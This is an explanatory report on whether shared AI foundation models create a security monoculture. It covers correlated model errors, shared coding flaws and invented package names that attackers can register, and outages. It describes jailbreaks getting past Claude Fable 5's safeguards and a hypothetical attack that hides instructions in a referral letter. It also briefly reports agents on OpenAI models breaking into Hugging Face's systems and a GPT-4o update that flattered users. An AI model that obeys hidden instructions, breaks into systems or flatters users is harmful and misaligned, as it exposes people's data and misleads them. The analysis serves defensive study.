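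The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website until 12 March 2024, four months after Microsoft admitted the error to the Board. The Board wanted Microsoft's leaders to publish a reform plan with deadlines and to consider putting security ahead of new features until security improved. It recommended that all cloud providers supply basic logs at no extra charge, adopt newer standards for proving identity, and report incidents more openly. It also wanted the government to be able to review approved cloud services again after a serious incident.

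The Board treated Microsoft's "ubiquitous and critical products" as a reason to demand higher standards from the company, but its main recommendations did not include a cap on market share or a requirement to use several suppliers. Omitting these measures is defensible for a theft of secrets, because dividing the 22 organisations between two equally secure providers would not have changed the expected loss, for the same reason as with a mix of operating systems. Moving them to a provider with better controls would have reduced it, so the case supports the 2003 report's complaint about the quality of a dominant supplier's software more than its argument for variety.

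Microsoft cooperated fully with the review. In July 2023 it had already promised to give more customers the logs at no extra charge, and that November it announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to replace outdated systems and improve its basic security. Because he served on the Board, his praise carries more weight than the company's own would. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House of Representatives committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the Board had identified.

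The government continued to depend on Microsoft. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. That July, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's document-sharing program, SharePoint, to attack servers that customers ran themselves. The victims included US government agencies. In September Senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft for negligence over security. The same month, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced discounts on Microsoft's cloud and office software that it expected to save about $3 billion in the first year. If an agency accepts the discount, its budget will reflect the saving but not the risk that its choice adds for other agencies.

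## Whether different foundation models share the same weaknesses

An agency that buys its e-mail and office software from Microsoft knows which company it depends on. This can be harder to tell with AI, because many companies sell assistants, search tools and programming aids that run on another company's foundation model. As with the products that contained OpenSSL, buyers can't tell from the brand names how much these products have in common.

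### Where the sharing happens

A foundation model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most applications use a copy held by the model's developer or a cloud company, sending each request over the Internet and getting back an answer. A weakness in the model, a bad update or a break-in at the provider can therefore affect every application that depends on it at once, much as a stolen signing key exposed nearly every Exchange Online account. But the provider can also correct the model for all of them in one place.

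Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Another company can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its own data, and sell the result under its own name. The original developer can't update these copies, so when it corrects a defect, only the companies that replace their copy benefit. The others keep using the defective version.

Separately trained models share no weights, but their developers collect much of the same public text, use similar training methods and sometimes train one model on another's answers. A common mistake in that text can end up in all the models, just as students at two universities made the same geometry errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

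Researchers first studied this kind of sharing out of concern for fairness. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) worried that every employer or lender might reject the same person because they all used related systems. They hypothesized that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, will produce more uniform outcomes. In their tests, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform. Sharing a foundation model only sometimes did, depending largely on how developers had adapted it.

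Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had already shown mathematically that a group can make worse decisions overall when all its members adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. Roughly speaking, a second employer that uses the same ranking of applicants repeats the first one's mistakes, while one that judges separately might avoid some of them. The argument involves no attacker or sudden shock, so it doesn't show how a shared model would hold up under attack. Its practical importance is also uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

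### Prompts, tools and filters

Ranum's objection to the 2003 report applies easily to AI. Two companies that use the same model usually give it different standing instructions, connect it to different tools and put different filters around it. A hostile document might mislead the model at both companies, but it can make a company lose data by e-mail only if that company lets its assistant send e-mail.

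Fine-tuning adds further differences. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports that ordinary, harmless-looking training data can shift a model's safeguards, so two products built on the same model may not be equally easy to misuse. They can still share weaknesses, since *One Leak Away* (2025) gives evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their pretrained base model.

Telling a model to write secure code seems to help only a little. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five models to write code for 50 security-sensitive tasks, first without security instructions and then with an instruction to follow good security practice. The share of programs with a flaw fell only from 64.8 to 60.8 percent. One model improved by 12 points and another got 2 points worse. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool counted the flaws, so someone else should repeat the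 measurement. Their interest in a high count matters less for the difference between the two figures.

Geer would answer that the deployments needn't be identical. If 10,000 firms use one model and their filters and settings protect 90 percent of them from an attack, 1,000 firms are still exposed. Whether that crosses his threshold depends on what the firms do and whether the attack can spread between them. A thousand separate thefts would be bad for those firms but would not be the cascade he had in mind.

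### How often models give the same wrong answer

Shared weaknesses are hardest to assess in separately trained models, because nobody can list what those models have in common. Researchers have instead measured how often they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It used the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Leaving out the questions that both got right prevents two accurate models from appearing similar merely because both are accurate.

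Questions on Helm have four options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60 percent of the time. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, so the chance rate there is lower, at 12.7 percent, but the average pair agreed 42.3 percent of the time. All the pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of those on Helm agreed more often than chance.

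Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predicted agreement. Two models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where the architecture was known. Accuracy mattered more, at least on Helm. In their regression, which allowed for who made the models, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average (better than roughly five models in six) agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than an average pair on Helm, and about 5 points more on Hugging Face. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, using a measure that accounts for the probability a model assigns to each answer.

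Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, stand out for making almost identical errors. Both got about 22 percent of the Helm questions wrong, or some 3,100 questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of these, differing on about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Two versions of Meta's Llama that did have a common base agreed slightly less, at 97 percent. A customer who bought both text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 for variety would have got almost none.

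### What the agreement figures leave out

One in three is too low a baseline for many questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose 70 percent of mistakes on a question fall on one option and 15 percent on each of the other two. When both are wrong, two models with nothing else in common would then give the same answer 53.5 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). Kim and colleagues acknowledged this problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses it by estimating the chance rate separately for each question, from the mistakes of the models outside the pair.

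An attacker can exploit a mistake that two models share whatever its cause, but the cause matters to a buyer. If the question itself is misleading, a third model will probably make the same mistake.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the mistakes of 24 models on multiple-choice tests. The largest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mainly from a single small model. The preference stayed with the letter when Ali rotated the options, so it did not reflect gaps in knowledge.

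Models' errors are also correlated on questions that aren't multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models on estimating quantities. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that give less weight to extreme cases, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That gap is hard to interpret because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction and the human figures come from other research.

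### The strongest models

The models in Kim and colleagues' data are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones from three different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges that had to pick the better of two answers. Each judge was right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs of answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, close to the 0.59 for Knight and Leveson's unlucky pair of programs. The judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

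Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was about the same between models from different companies (0.42) as between three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, it was 0.07. But much of that independence came from models that were right only about two thirds of the time, and a majority vote of all eleven models was slightly less accurate than a vote of the three from different companies.

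Some of the correlation may come from errors in the answer key. Suppose 3 percent of the labels are wrong, and two good judges otherwise make independent mistakes 5 percent of the time. On the mislabelled pairs, both judges usually give the right answer and are marked wrong, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.33 between their recorded errors. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10 percent of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the small models, but those models were wrong so often that a few bad labels would matter much less.

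Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for the difficulty of each pair, and the correlation among the leading models stayed almost the same. But they measured difficulty by how the small models did. Since the small models mostly failed on different pairs, the adjustment could not remove much of whatever made a pair hard for the leading models. The researchers say their experiment does not identify the cause.

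### Programs written by different models

Computer programs give a cleaner test because one can run them and check the results. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original missile-interceptor specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight programs passed the same admission test as in 1986 and went on to the million main tests, in which 27 never failed.

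Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, where independence would predict 115. That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the students' ratio of nearly ten, but a single bad program, which failed 10,469 tests, accounts for about three quarters of the 115 expected joint failures. Without that program, independence would predict only about 30 joint failures, while at least 419 were observed. By this measure, the agents' failures were at least as closely linked as the students'.

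The usual mistake was again geometrical. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Ron and colleagues found this mistake in programs written in Python, Rust and Pascal, and by several companies' agents. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs written by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a threefold improvement, compared with 19-fold for the students' programs. None of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so one Codex program did better than the average group of three. Nobody could have known this in advance, though, and these results come from only one specification.

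In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, with 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. After they discarded programs that failed three basic tests, 65.9 percent of the remaining pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. Voting among five programs from different models raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The corresponding figure for five programs from one model was 24 percent. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than it would if their failures were independent.

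Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when they asked for an unconventional solution. This counts against one part of Ranum's objection, at least for code. The stronger models in their study failed in more distinctive ways than the weak ones, whereas Kim and colleagues found the opposite. The tasks and measures differ, and most of these models were well behind the leading ones of 2026, so it is unclear whether models that are better at programming are becoming more alike.

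### Shared security flaws

Most of these mistakes would be useless to an attacker, but invented package names are an exception. Programmers get much of their code from public registries such as PyPI and npm, where anyone can publish a package. AI models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker who registers the name can then supply malicious code to people who follow the advice.

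Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and collected almost 200,000 answers. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common. The average overlap between two models' lists of invented names was about 0.22, so if each list had 1,000 names, about 360 would be on both.

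This overlap is the closest thing here to a monoculture in the 2003 sense, because a single malicious package could reach customers of four competing companies. The danger so far looks modest. Registry rules prevent outsiders from taking some of the names, and people had registered only about 1 percent of the invented names within six months. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov worked alone and has already corrected the original count of 127 shared names after finding that some were legitimate.

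How often different models invent the same item depends on the kind of item. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that 55 percent of the invented modules for the language Rust appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25 percent of other invented items.

Different models also make some of the same security mistakes when they write code. Blain and Noiseux tested seven models on 500 tasks and found one type of error in code from all seven. The models often left out a check on the amount of memory a program reserves for a list. The program calculates this amount by multiplying the number of items by their size. If the result is too large for the computer's arithmetic, it wraps round to a small number, and the program reserves too little memory. Blain and Noiseux suspect that the models learned to omit the check from C code on the Internet, most of which lacks it.

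Coffee's "pervasive carelessness" is a fair description of this. As with human programmers, a shared habit makes vulnerabilities easier for an attacker to find, but it doesn't provide a single exploit that works everywhere.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, measured how far recurring flaws are specific to one model. They recorded which flaws six models tended to put into web applications, then used these records to predict the flaws in new applications. Predictions based on a different model's record covered 16.4 percentage points fewer of the flaws than those based on the model's own. They still covered enough to suggest that the models share many weaknesses, though each also has its own. Automatic scanners identified the flaws, and the researchers did not establish that all of them could be exploited.

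A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion, but it is weak evidence. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, found that nine of 17 kinds of flaw appeared in scripts from all three tools they compared: ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. They used only nine scripts and had another AI model review them, with instructions to list no more than five problems in each.

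### From mistakes to attacks

A model's error, such as a wrong answer to a chemistry question, matters to security only if an attacker can cause it and the application then does something harmful, like installing a package or sending a file. Test scores don't measure whether the application would do so, which depends on the tools and filters around the model.

Error correlations on test questions are also a poor guide to whether one attack will work on several models. Test questions are a fixed sample, while an attacker chooses his inputs and can keep trying. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the correlation between their errors is only 0.07, as low as Hossain and colleagues found between the leading and the small models. Both models will still get about 16 of the same questions wrong. That overlap is small for someone averaging their answers, but if an attacker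 can use failures of this kind, he needs only one input that works on both.

High correlation between two models' errors is a good reason to doubt that one will catch the other's mistakes. Even when the correlation is low, an attack on one may still work on the other. Some hostile inputs written for one model do work on others, including models from different companies. Finding out how many deployed products a given input would compromise would require testing the products themselves, with their own instructions, tools and filters in place.

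## One foundation model or several: the arguments applied

When the developer of a hosted foundation model corrects it, every customer gets the correction almost immediately. No maker of desktop software could offer that in 2003, so the case for uniformity is stronger for hosted AI than it was for Windows. But a faulty update or a decision to switch the model off would affect every customer just as quickly.

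### Bad updates and outages

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial on a small group of users had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after the update, through the same central channel that had distributed it. This went better than the recovery from CrowdStrike's faulty file because the ChatGPT update hadn't crashed anyone's computer.

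On 10 June 2025 a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network, and ChatGPT and the applications built on OpenAI's models returned errors for much of the day. Customers with a second supplier could have switched to it during the outage. A second supplier would have been less help on 18 November 2025, when Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites, sent its own machines an oversized file that crashed them. Many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. As with OpenSSL, two competing products depended on a component that their customers had not chosen.

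### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few partners had. The order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly 19 days.

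The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and concluded that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the same reasoning could have justified suspending several companies' models at once, and a customer might have lost its second supplier along with its first. Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could have kept going with an older model from the same company, even though that provides hardly any diversity.

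Anthropic's correction was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases. Every user got the classifier, and its false alarms, as soon as the model returned. Anthropic acknowledged that it flagged harmless programming requests more often and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. BridgeMind, which runs coding benchmarks, claimed that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, but nobody has verified that figure. Suppliers often let business customers stay on a particular version of a model, but this would probably not have helped, because the classifier is separate from the model. Similarly, staying on an older version of CrowdStrike's software did not protect its more cautious customers from the faulty update.

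The episode also shows that the delay in patching has moved from customers to the vendor. Installing the correction took customers no time, but Anthropic needed up to 18 days to build it and satisfy the government. The correction dealt with only one technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. Geer's worry about unknown flaws therefore applies, since a jailbreak that nobody has reported may work against every customer of the same model.

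The opposite is mostly true of models with published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that developers cannot recall such models after release. That makes the models hard to correct, but it also means nobody could have switched off a customer's downloaded copy on 12 June, so they make a good reserve.

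### Expertise

Schneier's objection about scarce expertise applies even to a single foundation model, since few organisations know enough to secure one. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, but Amazon's researchers still found a way past the safeguards. A hospital running a downloaded model could not make a comparable effort. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 percent of financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because it came from outside suppliers.

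This is a strong argument for renting from a specialist, but a weaker one against renting from two, because each supplier secures its own model. The customer still has to decide which files the assistant can open and whether it can send e-mail, and can get these settings wrong. The Air Force workshop hoped to prevent such configuration mistakes with a standard set-up. Sharing a model does not prevent them, because each customer can still configure it differently. Someone who has learned to restrict one assistant's access can apply most of that knowledge to another.

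### A hospital with one model or two

Suppose a hospital uses a rented model to summarise patients' records and draft letters. For illustration, assume the supplier is out of service for 20 hours a year, two of them because of a failure like Cloudflare's that also stops its competitors. Each year there is also a 5 percent chance that an attacker steals records through the model, perhaps by hiding instructions in a referral letter it processes. A second supplier has the same figures.

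| Arrangement | Hours a year without an assistant | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 20 | 5 percent |
| Two models, both with access to the records | About 2 | 5 to nearly 10 percent |
| Two models, the second without access until the first fails | About 2, plus the time to switch | Slightly over 5 percent |

If the suppliers' outages were independent, they would overlap for about three minutes a year. The shared failures raise the overlap to two hours, still a tenth of the time lost with one model. With two connected models, the chance of theft stays at 5 percent if every attack works on both, and nearly doubles if attacks succeed or fail on each independently.

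Keeping the second model disconnected gives the hospital most of the continuity for very little extra risk, because the model would be in use for only about 18 hours a year. An attacker could plant a letter in March and wait until August, but the second model would process it only if staff happened to open that patient's record during an outage. Microsoft's defenders could not have recommended this arrangement for operating systems, because a spare set of Linux desktops would have cost a lot to keep ready. A rented model costs almost nothing while it is idle. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) gives the price of Fable 5 as $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $50 per million of output. At that price, a monthly trial on 1,000 invented records would cost about $100, assuming 5,000 tokens in and 1,000 out for each record. Paying someone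 to check the summaries would cost much more.

The hospital could reduce the harm from theft by letting each model open only the record of the patient the doctor is treating, so that a successful attack would usually expose one record instead of all of them. This restriction applies the workshop's principle of least privilege, and it matters more than the number of models. Using the second model to check the first one's summaries is less promising because separately trained models share many mistakes.

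A hospital may also decide that it needs no second model, because its staff can write letters themselves for 20 hours a year, as all hospitals' staff did until recently. But Fable 5's absence lasted about 450 hours, equal to about 22 years of outages in this example, and a hospital that had cut its staff in reliance on the assistant might not manage for that long. If all the hospitals in a city used the same model, moving patients to another hospital would not help either. A city could avoid this if half its hospitals used a different supplier, and no hospital would need to use two. But no single hospital has much reason to volunteer, which is the externality Felten described.

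### Market shares and switching

Such a division needs more than one good supplier. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,800 to 2,900, above the usual threshold for a highly concentrated market. However, none of the three exceeded the 50 percent cap that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. The estimates are nearly a year old in a fast-changing market, and they measure spending, not how many essential services depend on each supplier.

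Lock-in is harder to measure. A request to a language model is mostly ordinary text, so sending it to another company is technically far easier than moving an office from Windows to Linux. But an earlier Menlo survey, from mid-2025, found that only 11 percent of teams had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same one. These figures don't show whether teams stayed because they were satisfied or because switching was too hard. Executives told Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, in 2025 that switching was getting harder as they built agents, programs in which a model carries out many steps by itself, because a new model could disrupt instructions and safeguards tuned to the old one. A hospital would also need a new privacy contract and security review. Neither survey estimated how much switching would cost.

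Andreessen Horowitz also found that 37 percent of the companies it surveyed used five or more models. Much of this variety would not help in an outage, because companies tend to choose different models for different jobs. If a company writes code with one model and answers customers with another, losing either model stops the work it was doing unless the company has prepared the other to take over.

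A supplier can quickly change its terms for customers who stay. A week after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was about to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it by use. Android Authority reported that Anthropic postponed the change by a few days after complaints. Suppliers are entitled to make such changes, but customers who have tested an alternative are in a better position to object.

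### Researchers and financial regulators

Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, warned in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that a model adapted for many applications is a single point of failure for all of them. An attacker who plants harmful examples in the model's training data might affect every application built on it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) warned that a flaw in a widely used system could cause simultaneous failures in sectors such as finance and health care.

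The Bank of England distinguished two dangers in April 2025. Banks might all lose a service when their AI supplier fails, or they might all misjudge the same risk because their models share a weakness. The Bank compared the second danger to the collective mispricing of debt before the 2008 crisis. It can arise without an attack or an outage, and a backup model from another company would not necessarily prevent it. In the 2024 survey, three companies accounted for 44 percent of the outside model suppliers that firms named, and three accounted for 73 percent of the cloud suppliers. A bank that runs two models on one company's cloud would therefore have less protection than it might think.

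The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, had listed the same two problems, dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets, among its main concerns about AI in November 2024. It asked authorities to close gaps in their data and check whether existing rules were adequate. Britain has gone a little further. Since January 2025 its regulators have been able to set resilience standards for suppliers of any kind that the Treasury designates as critical to finance. Like the Cyber Safety Review Board after the Exchange Online theft, these bodies want dominant suppliers to be more reliable and have not proposed limiting their market share.

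Concentration may also help. Bommasani and his colleagues suggested that a foundation model could be a choke point for security, because applications inherit its strengths as well as its flaws. If a developer makes the model resistant to some attack, every application built on it may benefit. A few developers are also easier to inspect than thousands, though inspection only helps if the inspectors can report what they find. Six evaluators at one company can examine a model that millions of people use, whereas no inspectorate could visit every firm that trained its own.

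### Who pays the inspectors, and who lets them in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give evaluators the same access.

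Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess, no payment that depends on their findings, and funding that would continue after unwelcome conclusions. @stake, which had Microsoft as a major client, would have failed the first condition in 2003. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, fails it too. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

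METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, is in a better position. It says it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Six of its staff now have offices, computers and system access at Anthropic roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

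These terms are better than the terms Anthropic had sought. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

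An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on being invited back. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate for six days. The researchers told Reuters that they stood by their findings, but that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Geer could only suspect that @stake had acted to please Microsoft without being asked, whereas these researchers described a similar pressure themselves, which is to their credit.

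There is evidence on the other side, since Anthropic gave METR much deeper access five months after METR published a critical review of its risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that the report did not adequately support the company's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. One case can't show how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a product launch. Gyges makes a more basic objection, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei's comparison to government bank supervisors makes the arrangement look better than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

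OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months and can publicly explain the limits on its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He also passed on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

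Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for often approving the members of the evaluation teams and choosing the staff they could interview. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but critics who are not suing it have made similar complaints. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

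Employees have their own reasons to be careful. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni gave a similar account of his dismissal, while Wang said she was told it was for opening an executive's e-mail. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claims and OpenAI's denial. The company, which did not publish its evidence, said that all three had violated its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

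KJZZ does not mention Geer, but in both disputes someone at the company blamed conduct rather than opinions, and outsiders could not check the claim. Geer assessed Microsoft from outside, whereas these three worked for the company being assessed and helped outsiders understand it. Von Arx said that such people "help you find your blind spots". The evaluators' minimum conditions include candid private conversations with staff and protection for evaluators against retaliation, but not the same protection for the employees who talk to them.
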